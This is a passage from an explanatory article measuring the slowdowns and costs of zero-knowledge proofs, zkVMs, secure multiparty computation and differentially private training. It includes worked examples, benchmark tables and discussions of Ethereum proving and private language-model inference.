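| Shortest paths in a network | 0.3 ms | 850 s | about 2.8 million |

The last three figures are rough because the native times are rounded to a tenth of a millisecond. The fixed matrix needs so little computation because multiplying by a known constant doesn't require its own gate in Pinocchio, so a million such multiplications took only 1,000 gates. The programs at the bottom of the table mostly compare numbers, which takes a processor one instruction but has to be done bit by bit in a circuit.

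*On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016) then reduced the proof to three elements of an elliptic-curve group. The system, now called Groth16, became a standard choice for blockchains because such small proofs take little space to publish and little computation to check. Its prover remained slow. Thaler estimated in 2022 that it does the equivalent of at least 600 multiplications in the proof's number system for every gate.

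People used zero-knowledge proofs despite the overhead, for small circuits that experts had designed by hand. *Timing side channel in Groth16 proof generation*, from Zellic's audit of the private payment network Penumbra, includes a benchmark in which proving that a user may spend some money took a third of a second, an acceptable wait for a payment regardless of the overhead factor. The circuit had 34,630 constraints (equations the values must satisfy), so the proof took about ten microseconds per constraint.

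Larger jobs would take much longer. According to *Benchmarking ZKP Development Frameworks*, hashing 64 kilobytes with SHA-256, the most common standard hash function, takes 30 to 45 million constraints in circuits of this type. At Penumbra's speed, proving the hash would take five to seven minutes.

### From a million to ten thousand

Hand-designed circuits are slow to write and easy to get wrong. A zkVM instead uses one circuit that imitates a simple processor, so it can prove the correct execution of any program compiled for that processor. TinyRAM pioneered this approach, but its circuits were orders of magnitude larger than Pinocchio's for the same program. In 2022, Thaler estimated that zkVM circuits needed 100 to 1,000 gates per processor step, and that the total overhead of general-purpose SNARKs was one million to ten million times or more.

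In early 2025, Thaler wrote for a16z crypto that the overhead was still close to a millionfold and had not improved in a year. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2025) tested two widely used zkVMs, RISC Zero and SP1, on 58 programs. Programs that took milliseconds natively took seconds to hours in the zkVMs, even with a GPU generating the proofs.

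Some of that time is spent because compilers optimize code for ordinary processors, not for proving. They often replace a division with several quicker bit operations, which made one program 3.5 times faster on an ordinary processor. The same change made proving 40% slower on RISC Zero, because every instruction takes about as long to prove and the new code had more of them.

Thaler set out targets for general-purpose proof systems. At the first "speed stage", proving on a single processor thread takes at most 100,000 times as long as running the program. At the second, it takes at most 10,000 times as long, which Thaler thought was probably the level needed for mainstream use. Systems must meet these limits on a range of programs, without special circuits for common operations. From the second stage on, proofs must also be no larger than 256 kilobytes and take no more than 16 milliseconds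 to check.

Given those limits, proofs are still better suited to long programs. If checking a proof takes 16 milliseconds, the proof saves the verifier time only on programs that take longer than that to run. On a processor core running three billion cycles a second, those are programs of more than 48 million cycles.

Jolt, which Thaler and colleagues at a16z crypto develop, reached the first stage later in 2025. Most SNARKs have the prover commit to the value of every gate. Jolt instead treats each instruction as a lookup in an enormous table of inputs and results. Nobody has to write out the table, because it is regular enough for the verifier to calculate what it needs. The values the prover commits to are mostly zero or small, so committing to them takes little computation.

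According to a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup*, the prover then needed fewer than 800 multiplications per processor cycle. Each multiplied 256-bit numbers, which takes roughly 40 to 100 cycles, so 800 take 32,000 to 80,000 cycles. That agrees with the developers' claim that the overhead was under 100,000.

The 2026 version, Lattice Jolt, replaces elliptic curves with lattices. According to a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs*, this change lets the prover use 128-bit numbers, which makes it two to three times faster, and should also protect it against quantum computers. Lattice Jolt proves over two million cycles a second on a MacBook's processor and over ten million with the laptop's GPU. *Jolt*, the 2024 presentation of the original design, reported about 100,000 instructions a second on a MacBook.

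The release gives the overhead as "roughly 10,000x", without saying how many processor cores or whether the GPU is included. The answer depends a good deal on both. The table assumes that an unprotected core runs three billion cycles a second, as Thaler did, and that the prover keeps every core of the laptop busy:

| Version on a MacBook | Cycles proved per second | Factor by the clock | Factor in core-time, 12 cores | Factor in core-time, 16 cores |
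|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt, 2025, processor only | 500,000 | 6,000 | 72,000 | 96,000 |
| Lattice Jolt, 2026, processor only | 2 million | 1,500 | 18,000 | 24,000 |
| Lattice Jolt, 2026, with GPU | 10 million | 300 | – | – |

The 2025 claim of under 100,000 fits the last column. It also fits the other speed reported at the time, a million cycles a second on 32 cores, which again gives 96,000. On the same measure, Lattice Jolt's factor is closer to 20,000 than to 10,000. With the GPU, a user waits only 300 times as long, but that doesn't measure the work, since the GPU has thousands of small cores that the unprotected program leaves idle. All these factors would be higher against a modern core that completes several instructions per cycle.

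Thaler expected zkVMs to reach the second speed stage, which requires proving 300,000 cycles a second on one thread, by early 2027. Two million cycles a second spread evenly over 12 to 16 cores is only 125,000 to 167,000 per core. A thread running alone may be faster because it doesn't share memory with others, but probably not twice as fast. Lattice Jolt does meet the stage's limit on proof size, with proofs under 100 kilobytes. So the target looks close but not yet met by Thaler's criteria.

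A second forecast has gone less well. In a16z crypto's *3 ways crypto goes beyond crypto in 2026*, Thaler predicted that by the end of 2026 a single GPU would prove a processor's work as fast as the processor did it. That would require proving three billion cycles a second, 300 times Lattice Jolt's speed on the MacBook's GPU. A data-centre GPU is faster than a laptop's, but nowhere near 300 times faster.

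Memory is also a constraint. Lattice Jolt uses about 200 bytes for each cycle it proves, so two gigabytes, about the most a phone can spare, is enough for ten million cycles, which an ordinary processor core runs in three milliseconds. Longer programs need more memory or a prover that works through them in pieces.

### Flock, and the price of generality

The slowdown can be much smaller for one fixed task. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) presents a prover for large batches of standard hash functions, which account for much of the work in blockchains. SNARKs are usually inefficient at hashing, but Flock avoids this by working directly on bits. Every hash in a batch uses the same circuit, so Flock also doesn't need to keep track of a program's memory and branches.

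In Rothblum's account, proving a SHA-256 computation took about 170 times as long as running it, and proving a Keccak computation, the hash function that Ethereum uses, took 245 times as long. Both measurements used one core of an Apple M4 Max. An earlier a16z crypto article, *Boosting Lasso+Jolt through faster commitments*, projected that a related design would reach 5,000 Keccak steps a second on one thread. Flock reaches 30,700, though on a different machine.

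Rothblum acknowledges that the plain version did not use the chip's dedicated hashing instructions and computed one hash at a time, which made it harder to apply one instruction to many hashes at once. If the dedicated instructions made SHA-256 five times faster, the factor would rise from 170 to 850. Rothblum reasonably argues that including them would make the baseline misleading for bit-level computation in general, which has no such instructions. But a company deciding whether to pay for proofs of SHA-256 would include them in its baseline.

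The low factor also depends on batch size. *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) describes a system that matches or beats Flock's top speed on all three hash functions tested. It took 6.2 milliseconds to prove the hash of a single two-kilobyte message, 4.2 times faster than Flock. Hashing such a message takes about 4.6 microseconds at the speed of Rothblum's baseline, so the factor for one message is about 1,300 with Setty's system and over 5,000 with Flock.

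At full speed, Flock would need about 24 milliseconds for the 64 kilobytes that take five to seven minutes at Penumbra's rate. This comparison exaggerates the progress because it mixes machines and software of different ages. In Bünz and colleagues' own tests, Flock was over 500 times faster than the best elliptic-curve system they measured. It remains a research prototype that cannot prove arbitrary programs. Rothblum, who works at Succinct, hopes to build the same ideas into the company's zkVM, SP1.

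### Proving Ethereum's blocks

Ethereum is the largest test of general-purpose proving so far. Thaler's factor of 40,000 in dollars compares a proving cost of up to $1 million a year with the $25 worth of computing that a node does. The Ethproofs team's December 2025 figure is under a cent per block. At one block every twelve seconds, that comes to less than $27,000 a year, which would lower the factor to about 1,000.

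The new factor is rough, because Ethproofs distrusted its own dollar figures and a node's workload may have changed since Thaler's estimate. Even so, proving every block once would cost about a tenth of the $250,000 a year that 10,000 nodes would otherwise spend repeating the same work.

However, some blocks are harder to prove than average, and an attacker could create them on purpose. In tests for the Ethereum Foundation, Hagopian and colleagues look for the hardest ones by filling each block with a single operation, such as one hash function, up to Ethereum's limit. Users pay a fee for each operation based on how long it takes to run, but some operations take far more work to prove than their fees reflect. Enough of them in one block could make provers fall behind and stall the network. If better software can't fix this, Ethereum will have to raise the fees for those operations or change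 other rules. Proving also has to continue without interruption, and Thaler doubted that a network should depend on dozens of GPUs never failing.

### Proving what an AI model computed

A proof of inference would let customers check that a company ran the model they paid for and not a cheaper one. It could also keep the model's weights secret from customers but, unlike FHE, it wouldn't hide their prompts from the company.

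A zkVM is a poor tool for proving a language model's computation. As Gassmann and colleagues note, zkVMs have no parallel execution and no built-in support for the fractional numbers that most models use. A model with eight billion weights needs about 16 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. Even if each took one cycle, Lattice Jolt on a MacBook's GPU would need 27 minutes to prove each token. A good laptop can produce a token from such a model in about a tenth of a second, so proving it would take around 16,000 times as long. At 200 bytes per cycle, the prover would also need 3.2 terabytes of memory.

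Special-purpose provers can do much better because most of a model's running time goes to multiplying matrices, and a product is much easier to check than to compute. To check that A × B = C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C × r. For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, this check takes 48 million multiplications, compared with 64 billion to compute the product. A prover can use the same shortcut and doesn't have to commit to every step. Thaler's protocol for regular calculations, with its factor of 10 to 100, uses this kind of structure.

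The operations between the matrix multiplications are the difficult part. A common activation function replaces every negative number with zero, which requires a comparison, and comparisons made Pinocchio's worst programs so slow. Suppose matrix multiplication is 99% of a model's work and is slowed by a factor of 50, while the remaining 1% is slowed by a factor of 100,000. The overall slowdown is then a factor of about 1,050, nearly all of it from the 1%.

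In *The Cost of Intelligence* (2023), Cao, Cosby and colleagues ran six existing proof systems on simple neural networks of increasing size and measured how time and memory grew. They concluded that commercial use required a prover designed for neural networks.

### Was the speed bought with weaker security?

Some of the speedup came from weaker security, at least in certain systems. A system has n bits of security if breaking it takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cryptographers normally insist on 128 bits. Thaler calls 100 bits the bare minimum for anything valuable and notes that some deployed SNARKs fall below that. An attack is about 270 million times easier at 100 bits than at 128. Thaler believes developers accept the lower security only because full security would make their systems slower.

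The cheating example shows one way a proof system loses bits of security. A false proof passes if the verifier picks a point where two different polynomials agree, and longer programs have more such points. According to a16z crypto, a typical hash-based SNARK using 128-bit numbers loses about 30 bits on a program with a billion steps, leaving 98. Lattice Jolt's loss grows with the logarithm of the program's length, so it would lose only about five bits, which standard techniques can restore.

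Many hash-based systems have also relied on unproven mathematics. Their verifiers sample a few positions in the committed data to check that it is close to a valid polynomial. The number of samples they need depends on "proximity gaps", which describe how reliably such sampling detects bad data. Developers often assumed better detection than anyone had proved, and so used fewer samples. a16z crypto reports that some of the strongest of these assumptions have turned out to be false. Taking more samples fixes the problem but makes proofs longer and slower to check. It also makes them slower to produce in systems that use one proof to confirm another.

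Hash functions such as Poseidon, which were designed to take less computation to prove, reduced the work further. Rothblum and a16z crypto both distrust them, because their algebraic structure gives attackers more to exploit and they have been tested much less than SHA-256. Rothblum argues that Flock makes standard hashes efficient enough to prove that they can be used instead. The Ethereum Foundation has also announced that it is moving away from hash functions like Poseidon.

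Since a16z crypto is promoting a rival to hash-based systems, it has an interest in stressing their weaknesses. But the overall fall in overhead does not seem to depend on weaker security settings. Pinocchio was designed for 128-bit security in 2013, while Ginger, an earlier system, allowed up to a one-in-a-million chance that a false proof would pass. Lattice Jolt also targets 128 bits, and its new cryptography made it faster. The released version is not yet zero-knowledge, according to The Quantum Insider's *a16z Crypto Rebuilds Jolt Proof System With Post-Quantum Security And Faster Performance*, though experience with Pinocchio suggests that adding this property need not add much overhead.

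Errors in the code are a harder problem. A single missing constraint can let a proof of a false statement be accepted, whatever the security level. Thaler wrote in 2025 that zkVMs were still full of bugs, and that projects paying for proofs were often only pretending that the proofs protected them. The special circuits that speed up common operations are especially risky because programmers write them by hand. The Ethereum Foundation plans to require proofs from several combinations of zkVM and Ethereum software, so that a bug in one is less likely to do harm. This would multiply the cost of proving by roughly the number of proofs required.

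Thaler sees formal verification as the only real solution, first of the protocol, then of the verifier's code and finally of the prover's. Even then, the Fiat–Shamir transformation could have weaknesses, because its security proofs treat the hash function as perfectly random. Thaler also expects some future vulnerabilities to be fixable only by making systems much slower, and therefore regards speed records as tentative until a zkVM has a verified verifier. Verifying the prover's code will take longer, and Thaler did not expect any zkVM to achieve it before 2029.

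## Secure multiparty computation: cheap arithmetic, expensive communication

FHE and SNARKs are slow because they add computation. MPC was slow for the same reason at first, but its cryptography became so fast that the parties can now spend more time and money sending messages than computing. By 2013, a processor could prepare one encrypted logic gate in about 15 nanoseconds, but sending it over a gigabit connection took about 320 nanoseconds.

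The two main methods are garbled circuits, which send a lot of data in a few rounds of messages, and secret sharing, which usually sends less data in more rounds.

### A garbled AND gate

Suppose Alice and Bob each run a company and want to know whether they both favour a merger, but neither wants to admit interest to someone who doesn't share it. Each has a secret bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and they need the AND of the two. Andrew Yao devised a method for this in the 1980s:

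1. Alice picks two random strings, called labels, for each of the gate's three wires. On her own input wire, A0 stands for 0 and A1 for 1. B0 and B1 do the same for Bob's input, and C0 and C1 for the output.
2. She encrypts C1 so that only someone with both A1 and B1 can open it. She encrypts C0 three times, once for each of the other pairs of input labels. She shuffles the four ciphertexts and sends them to Bob.
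3. She also sends the label for her own bit. Bob can't tell whether it is A0 or A1, because both are random.
4. Bob gets the label for his bit by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which Alice offers both B0 and B1, Bob receives only the one he chooses, and Alice doesn't learn which.
5. Bob's two labels open exactly one of the four ciphertexts. He finds C0 or C1, and Alice tells him which bit it stands for.

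If Bob's bit is 0, he gets C0 whatever Alice wanted, so he learns nothing about her bit. If his bit is 1, the answer reveals her bit, but any correct answer would.

In a longer circuit, Bob uses the output label as an input to the next gate without knowing what it stands for. Each table of ciphertexts can be used only once, because a second set of labels would let Bob decrypt more rows. *Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation in Practice* (Evans, 2016) contrasts this with an ordinary chip, which does the same operation by moving some electrons a few nanometres and can reuse the gate indefinitely.

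### A sum from secret shares

Now suppose Alice, Bob and Carol want to know the total of their salaries, which are 52, 61 and 47 thousand dollars. They agree to keep only the last three digits of every result. Each of them splits their salary into three random-looking shares, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Alice's share | Bob's share | Carol's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's salary, 52 | 310 | 925 | 817 |
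| Bob's salary, 61 | 704 | 138 | 219 |
| Carol's salary, 47 | 466 | 590 | 991 |
| Column total, last three digits | 480 | 653 | 027 |

The shares of Alice's salary add up to 2,052, and dropping the thousands leaves her salary, 052. Any two of the shares are consistent with every possible salary, so they reveal nothing without the third. Each person adds up one column and publishes the total. The three totals add up to 1,160, and dropping the thousands again leaves 160, the correct sum of the salaries.

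Alice and Bob could still work out Carol's salary by subtracting their own salaries from 160. MPC can't prevent this, because it hides only what participants can't work out from the answer and their own inputs.

Parties can add shared numbers without sending any messages beyond those needed to hand out the shares and publish the result, but multiplying requires more. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Demystifying the multiverse of MPC protocols*, describe the standard technique. Before the real data arrive, the parties prepare shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. To multiply x by y, they publish d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random, and then use the identity xy = c + db + ea + de. If x = 6, y = 7, a = 2 and b = 4, then c = 8, d = 4 and e = 3, and the sum is 8 + 16 + 6 + 12 = 42. Since d and e are public, each party can calculate its share of the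 product without further messages.

Each multiplication therefore needs a round of messages. The parties can do many independent multiplications in the same round, but they have to wait when one multiplication depends on the result of another.

### From milliseconds to nanoseconds per gate

For about twenty years, MPC was almost entirely theoretical. The first notable general-purpose system was Fairplay, which compiled ordinary-looking programs into garbled circuits. Malkhi, Nisan and colleagues (2004) report that Fairplay took 1.25 seconds to compare two 32-bit numbers on a local network and 4.01 seconds over a slow wide-area connection.

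The circuit for this comparison had 254 gates, so the run took about five milliseconds per gate on the local network. But oblivious transfers took 91% of the time, and evaluating the gates took only 0.3%. The comparison needed 32 oblivious transfers, one for each bit of one party's number. A database search with 1,229 gates needed only six and finished in 0.49 seconds, or 0.4 milliseconds per gate. Fairplay's time per gate therefore depends heavily on how many inputs the program has.

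Later researchers cut both the computation per gate and the number of ciphertexts. Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2015) list the main steps in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, and Rosulek and Roy added the last one in *Three Halves Make a Whole?*:

| Technique | What it removed | Ciphertexts per AND gate | Ciphertexts per XOR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scheme, 1980s | – | 4 | 4 |
| Point-and-permute, 1990 | Trying all four ciphertexts to find the right one | 4 | 4 |
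| Row reduction, 1999 | One ciphertext per gate | 3 | 3 |
| Free XOR, 2008 | All encryption and traffic for XOR gates | 3 | 0 |
| Half gates, 2015 | Another ciphertext per AND gate | 2 | 0 |
| Slicing and dicing, 2021 | Half a ciphertext per AND gate | about 1.5 | 0 |

*Improved Garbled Circuit*, by Kolesnikov and Schneider, introduced free XOR. Alice picks one secret string R and makes the two labels on every wire differ by R. For each XOR gate, she sets the output label for 0 to A0 XOR B0, where A0 and B0 are the input labels for 0. Bob then XORs the two labels he holds. If exactly one input is 1, the result includes R and is the label for 1. If both are 1, the two copies of R cancel and he gets the label for 0. Circuit designers could then save work by replacing AND gates with XOR gates wherever possible.

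An AND gate needs only one ciphertext if one of the parties knows one of its inputs, but inside a circuit usually neither does. Half gates solve this by splitting the gate in two. Alice picks a random bit r and rewrites a AND b as (a AND r) XOR (a AND (r XOR b)). She knows r, and Bob can safely learn r XOR b because r hides b. Each half needs one ciphertext, and the XOR that combines them needs none. Bob has to do two hash computations per AND gate instead of one, but Zahur and colleagues measured running times up to 25% shorter because the parties sent up to a third less data.

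Other improvements made the software faster without changing the tables. Malkhi and colleagues had noticed that Fairplay's processor and network sat idle waiting for each other. Fairplay also produced the whole circuit before using it. Evans estimated that storing a circuit of four trillion gates would take 1.2 petabytes. With pipelining, Alice sends each gate as soon as it is ready, and Bob evaluates it and discards it. *Faster Secure Two-Party Computation Using Garbled Circuits* (Huang, Evans and colleagues, 2011) reported about 10 microseconds per gate on circuits with over a billion gates.

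JustGarble (2013) replaced the hash function with AES, an encryption method that ordinary processors have dedicated instructions for. This made the computation about 13 times faster for Alice, whose time per gate fell from about 200 nanoseconds to 15, and about seven times faster for Bob, whose time fell from about 50 to 7. These times exclude the network. *Garbling Techniques* (Evans, 2016) compares the new times with older ones of about 2,000 and 1,000 nanoseconds that include the network, so its figures overstate the computational speedup as more than 130 times.

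Some of this speed came from a choice that weakened security. JustGarble uses AES with one fixed key, and cryptographers later found an attack on half gates that use fixed-key AES. The attack gets easier as the circuit grows. With 80-bit labels and a billion gates, the attack takes about 2⁵⁰ steps instead of 2⁸⁰.

The time per gate fell from milliseconds in 2004 to 10 microseconds in 2011 and about 15 nanoseconds in 2013, but only the first two figures cover a complete run. Fairplay also made two copies of each circuit as a partial check against cheating, which Huang and colleagues did not. The data sent for each AND gate, however, has fallen less than threefold over the method's whole history.

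### What the computing bill leaves out

*Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, 2017) charts the estimated cost from 2004 to 2017 of a garbled circuit with four trillion gates, about the size needed to align two genetic sequences of 10,000 letters each. The chart starts with Fairplay at about half a million euros. For semi-honest security, where the parties follow the protocol but may snoop, the scale ends at one euro, so the chart shows at most a 500,000-fold fall. The abstract gives a larger fall of about seven orders of magnitude in a decade, which would bring half a million euros down to five cents.

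Malicious security, which also protects against cheating, was far more expensive. A dishonest Alice could garble a different circuit, such as one that outputs Bob's secret. The standard defence, called cut-and-choose, has Alice garble many copies of the circuit. Bob picks some at random for her to open, and they use the rest only if the opened ones are correct. Evans estimates that reasonable security requires over 100 copies. At Fairplay's prices, the four-trillion-gate computation would then cost over €50 million.

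A defence with less overhead is dual execution, which Huang, Katz and Evans describe in *Quid-Pro-Quo-tocols*. Alice and Bob run the computation twice, swapping roles in between, and then securely check that the results match. This only about doubles the work, but a cheater may learn one extra bit about the other party's data. One bit may not matter much if the data is a long genetic sequence, but in the merger example it is the entire secret.

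The chart assumes that bandwidth is free. Evans's own example of a joint signature shows how much this leaves out. Two certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, each hold half of a signing key and sign a certificate together without ever assembling the key. This takes 22 billion gates. The last column scales the semi-honest cost up to four trillion gates:

| Where the two machines are | Signature, semi-honest | Signature, dual execution | Four trillion gates, semi-honest |
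|---|---|---|---|
| Same Amazon cloud region | $0.33 | $0.65 | $60 |
| Amazon in Virginia and in California | $8.54 | $17.07 | $1,550 |
| Amazon and Microsoft clouds | about $37 | about $74 | $6,700 |

The computation is the same in every row, so nearly all of the difference in cost is the charge for moving data. With half gates and 80-bit labels, 22 billion AND gates produce 440 gigabytes of ciphertexts, so the extra cost is about two cents a gigabyte between Amazon's regions and eight cents between the two companies' clouds.

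Scaling up the 33 cents suggests that the cost of computing fell roughly 10,000-fold from Fairplay's half a million euros. The chart's figure for 2017 may be lower, since the 33 cents also pays for time the machines spend waiting for data. But the cheapest row is also the least realistic, because two authorities that don't trust each other have good reason not to keep their halves of the key with the same cloud provider. Separating the halves makes the signature over 100 times as expensive.

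Even the cheapest signature, at 33 cents, takes over a million times as long to compute with MPC as without it. In another of Evans's examples, two machines cost about $15 for 17 hours. At that rate, 33 cents pays for about 22 minutes, or 60 nanoseconds per gate including communication, while an ordinary computer can make such a signature in less than a millisecond. Evans similarly estimated in 2016 that MPC in general still cost millions of times as much as ordinary computation. Protocols designed specifically for joint signatures are much more efficient, but they can't do anything else.

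### Twenty-five protocols on the same machines

De Viti and colleagues tested 25 general-purpose protocols in the same software framework in December 2025. The four tasks were comparing two lists of numbers, sorting a list, multiplying two matrices and computing an inner product (multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the results). Most runs had three parties with one processor core each. The protocols differed in whether they protected against cheating and in whether they needed an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the parties are corrupt.

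No protocol was best at everything. Among the semi-honest protocols with an honest majority, garbled circuits were the fastest at comparisons but sent an enormous amount of data, because they represented each bit as a 128-bit label. Secret sharing was much better at inner products and matrix operations.

One form of secret sharing shows why. It splits each number into three shares and gives each of three parties two of them. To multiply x by y, the parties must multiply each share of x by each share of y, which makes nine products. Each party can calculate three of these without communicating. It then adds them up, masks the sum with a random number and sends the result to one neighbour, so that every party holds two shares of the product xy. For an inner product, each party can add up all its products first and still send only one number.

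With 64-bit numbers, the three parties therefore send 24 bytes in total for an inner product of any length. A garbled circuit needs about 4,000 AND gates for each 64-bit multiplication, and each gate requires sending 32 bytes. For the lists of 65,536 numbers in De Viti and colleagues' test, the multiplications alone would require sending about 8.6 gigabytes.

When bandwidth is low, a protocol with stronger security can also be faster. De Viti and colleagues compared semi-honest garbled circuits with a secret-sharing protocol that also protects against cheating, on connections limited to 1, 5, 10 or 20 gigabits per second. Garbled circuits were faster at high bandwidth, but the secret-sharing protocol was faster at low bandwidth because it sent much less data.

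Protocols based on secret sharing usually detect cheating with authentication codes. Along with every shared number x, the parties hold shares of αx, where α is a number that nobody knows. A party that changes its share of x cannot make the matching change to αx, so the final check fails. The parties also have to test the random numbers prepared for multiplications, and discard some of them. All of this takes far less work than garbling a circuit dozens of times.

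The most demanding setting is one in which most of the parties may cheat. For protocols designed for this setting, De Viti and colleagues report sorting only 128 numbers, compared with 1,024 in the other settings, and computing inner products of lists only a 64th as long. They find that such protocols can run short of bandwidth unless the task is mostly arithmetic. Speed also varied widely among protocols for the same setting. Some of those that resist a cheating minority took about 35 times as long to sort as the fastest one, although they sent less data.

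The study has no unprotected baseline, so it gives no overhead factors. It also makes protocols with many rounds look better than they should, because all the machines were connected to the same switch, and De Viti and colleagues varied the bandwidth but not the delay.

### Private language models

A user can run a language model under MPC by splitting a prompt into shares and sending them to several servers, which jointly compute the answer. Unlike FHE, this protects the prompt only if the servers don't collude, so a company offering this service has to find independent operators for some of the servers.

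The matrix multiplications need little traffic. In a model the size of Llama-2-7B, they produce about 42,000 numbers per token in each of 32 layers. If three servers each send one 64-bit number for every number produced, they send about 33 megabytes per token in total. A garbled circuit for the same seven billion multiplications would require sending about 900 terabytes.

The other operations are harder, as they are for FHE and SNARKs. Softmax and activation functions involve comparisons, exponentials and divisions, which take the servers many rounds of communication. If each layer needed 100 rounds, one token would need 3,200. At half a millisecond per round within a data centre, the servers would spend 1.6 seconds per token waiting for messages. The wait would be over five minutes if the servers were on different continents and each round took 100 milliseconds. They cannot avoid the delay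 by generating several tokens of an answer at once, because each token depends on the one before.

PUMA, a three-server system that Ye Dong and colleagues published in 2023, took about five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B. A good laptop running the model without protection needs about a tenth of a second, so PUMA took about 3,000 times as long and, because it used three servers, about 9,000 times as much machine time. Newer software and GPUs should reduce this overhead.

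Even so, MPC no longer has a clear lead over FHE for this task. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) said that the best FHE software was thousands of times slower than MPC in typical applications. By January 2026, Park and colleagues estimated that a similar model would take 33 seconds per token under FHE, though with eight GPUs and most of the prompt unencrypted.

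### The engineers' bill

For many projects, neither computing nor bandwidth is the largest expense. Evans estimated what two research projects would have cost if everyone involved had earned market wages:

| Task | Running time | Computing cost | Cost of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching 35,000 doctors to 30,000 hospital posts | 17 hours | about $15 | about $1 million |
| Linear regression on a million records with 200 variables, split between two parties | 40 minutes | about $0.50 | about $2 million |

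Labour cost about 67,000 times as much as computing in the first project and four million times as much in the second. The ratios would be lower in routine use, because the researchers were inventing methods that others can now reuse. If 1,000 organisations used the matching software, the $1 million labour cost would come to $1,000 each, still 67 times the computing cost of a run.

Better tools would reduce this expense, but much of the work isn't programming. Evans and colleagues point out that organisations also need to trust the software, work out what the result might reveal about their data, and explain the risks to managers who don't know cryptography. Before the Boston pay study, for instance, the organisers held a series of meetings to explain the risks and benefits of taking part to the people involved, which faster protocols would not have shortened.

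## Differential privacy: a price paid in accuracy

MPC kept Alice's, Bob's and Carol's salaries secret during the calculation, but Alice and Bob could still work out Carol's salary from the total. Differential privacy limits this kind of leak by making the published result slightly wrong. Mathematicians have proved that some error is unavoidable, so faster computers can't remove it, but a larger dataset can make the error too small to matter.

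### What epsilon limits

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the following definition. Take two datasets, d and d′, that are identical except that only one of them includes a certain person's record. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

One person's record can make a result at most e^ε times as likely as it would otherwise be, where ε is epsilon, apart from a small probability δ that this limit fails. The limit is 1.1 times at an epsilon of 0.1, 2.7 times at 1, and about 3,000 times at 8.

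Suppose a statistician publishes the population of a hamlet at an epsilon of 0.1. The standard method for counts adds noise from a Laplace distribution, so the probability of an error of size x is proportional to e^(−0.1x). If 12 people live in the hamlet, the chance of publishing "20" is proportional to e^(−0.8). If 13 people live there, it is proportional to e^(−0.7), which is about 1.1 times as large. Someone who reads "20" therefore learns almost nothing about whether a thirteenth person lives there.

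They also learn little about the hamlet, since the count is off by ten on average. The average error is 1/epsilon, so keeping it within 1% of the population requires at least 100/epsilon inhabitants, which is 1,000 people at an epsilon of 0.1 and 100 people at an epsilon of 1. With ten times as many people, the statistician can use an epsilon one-tenth as large and keep the same relative accuracy.

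If the statistician published the hamlet's population 100 times with fresh noise each time, readers could average the noise away. The epsilons of separate releases therefore add up, in this case to 10. Statisticians call the total epsilon they are willing to allow the privacy budget, and every additional table uses some of it.

### Training a model with noise

A trained model is also a published result, and people can sometimes extract individual training examples from it. The usual protection is DP-SGD, which adds noise during training. Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's weights that would improve its answers. Abadi and colleagues' version works as follows:

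1. The software picks a random group of examples and computes a separate gradient for each.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length. If the maximum is 3, the gradient (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (1.8, 2.4).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the sum and divides by the size of the group.
4. It adjusts the weights accordingly and adds the privacy loss from this step to a running total.

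In their main image experiment, Abadi and colleagues clipped each image's gradient to a maximum length of 3 and added noise with a standard deviation of 18, six times the most that any one image could contribute. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 images per step roughly doubles the sum of the gradients but doesn't change the size of the noise, so the signal is clearer. However, using more images per step also increases the privacy loss.

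Part of the early progress came from a better method of adding up the privacy losses during training. With one set of noise and sampling settings, the best earlier method could guarantee only an epsilon of 9.34 after 100 passes through the data. Abadi and colleagues' method guaranteed an epsilon of 1.26 for the same training. After 400 passes, the figures were 24.22 and 2.55. The new method gave a much stronger privacy guarantee without changing the model's accuracy.

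### The record on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, cats and dogs. Models train on 50,000 of them and classify the rest. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues reached 67% accuracy at an epsilon of 2, 70% at 4 and 73% at 8.

Without privacy, the same procedure reached about 80%. But in both cases the team took the layers that detect local patterns from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs that they treated as public. The same type of network reached 86% when they trained all of it on CIFAR-10 without privacy, and the best networks of the time reached 96.5%. Accuracy at an epsilon of 8 was therefore 7, 13 or 23.5 percentage points lower, depending on the baseline.

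In 2021, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh showed that privately trained networks did better with hand-designed image filters than with learned ones. They concluded that private learning needed either much more data or features learned from public images. A year later, Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 40-layer network privately from scratch. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) still uses their results as its baseline.

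| Work | Epsilon | Other images used | Private accuracy | Best non-private accuracy of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abadi and colleagues, 2016 | 8 | CIFAR-100 | 73% | 96.5% |
| Tramèr and Boneh, 2021 | 3 | none | 69.3% | about 99% |
| Tramèr and Boneh, 2021 | 2 | ImageNet, without labels | about 93% | about 99% |
| De and colleagues, 2022 | 8 | none | 81.4% | about 99% |
| De and colleagues, 2022 | 1 | none | 56.4% | about 99% |
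| De and colleagues, 2022 | 1 | ImageNet | about 95% | about 99% |

De and colleagues improved accuracy when training from scratch by using larger groups of images, a deeper network and careful tuning. They also averaged each image's gradient over several distorted copies of the image before clipping it, which reduces the randomness without using more of the privacy budget. At an epsilon of 4 they reached 73.5% accuracy, matching the 2016 result at half the epsilon and without using CIFAR-100.

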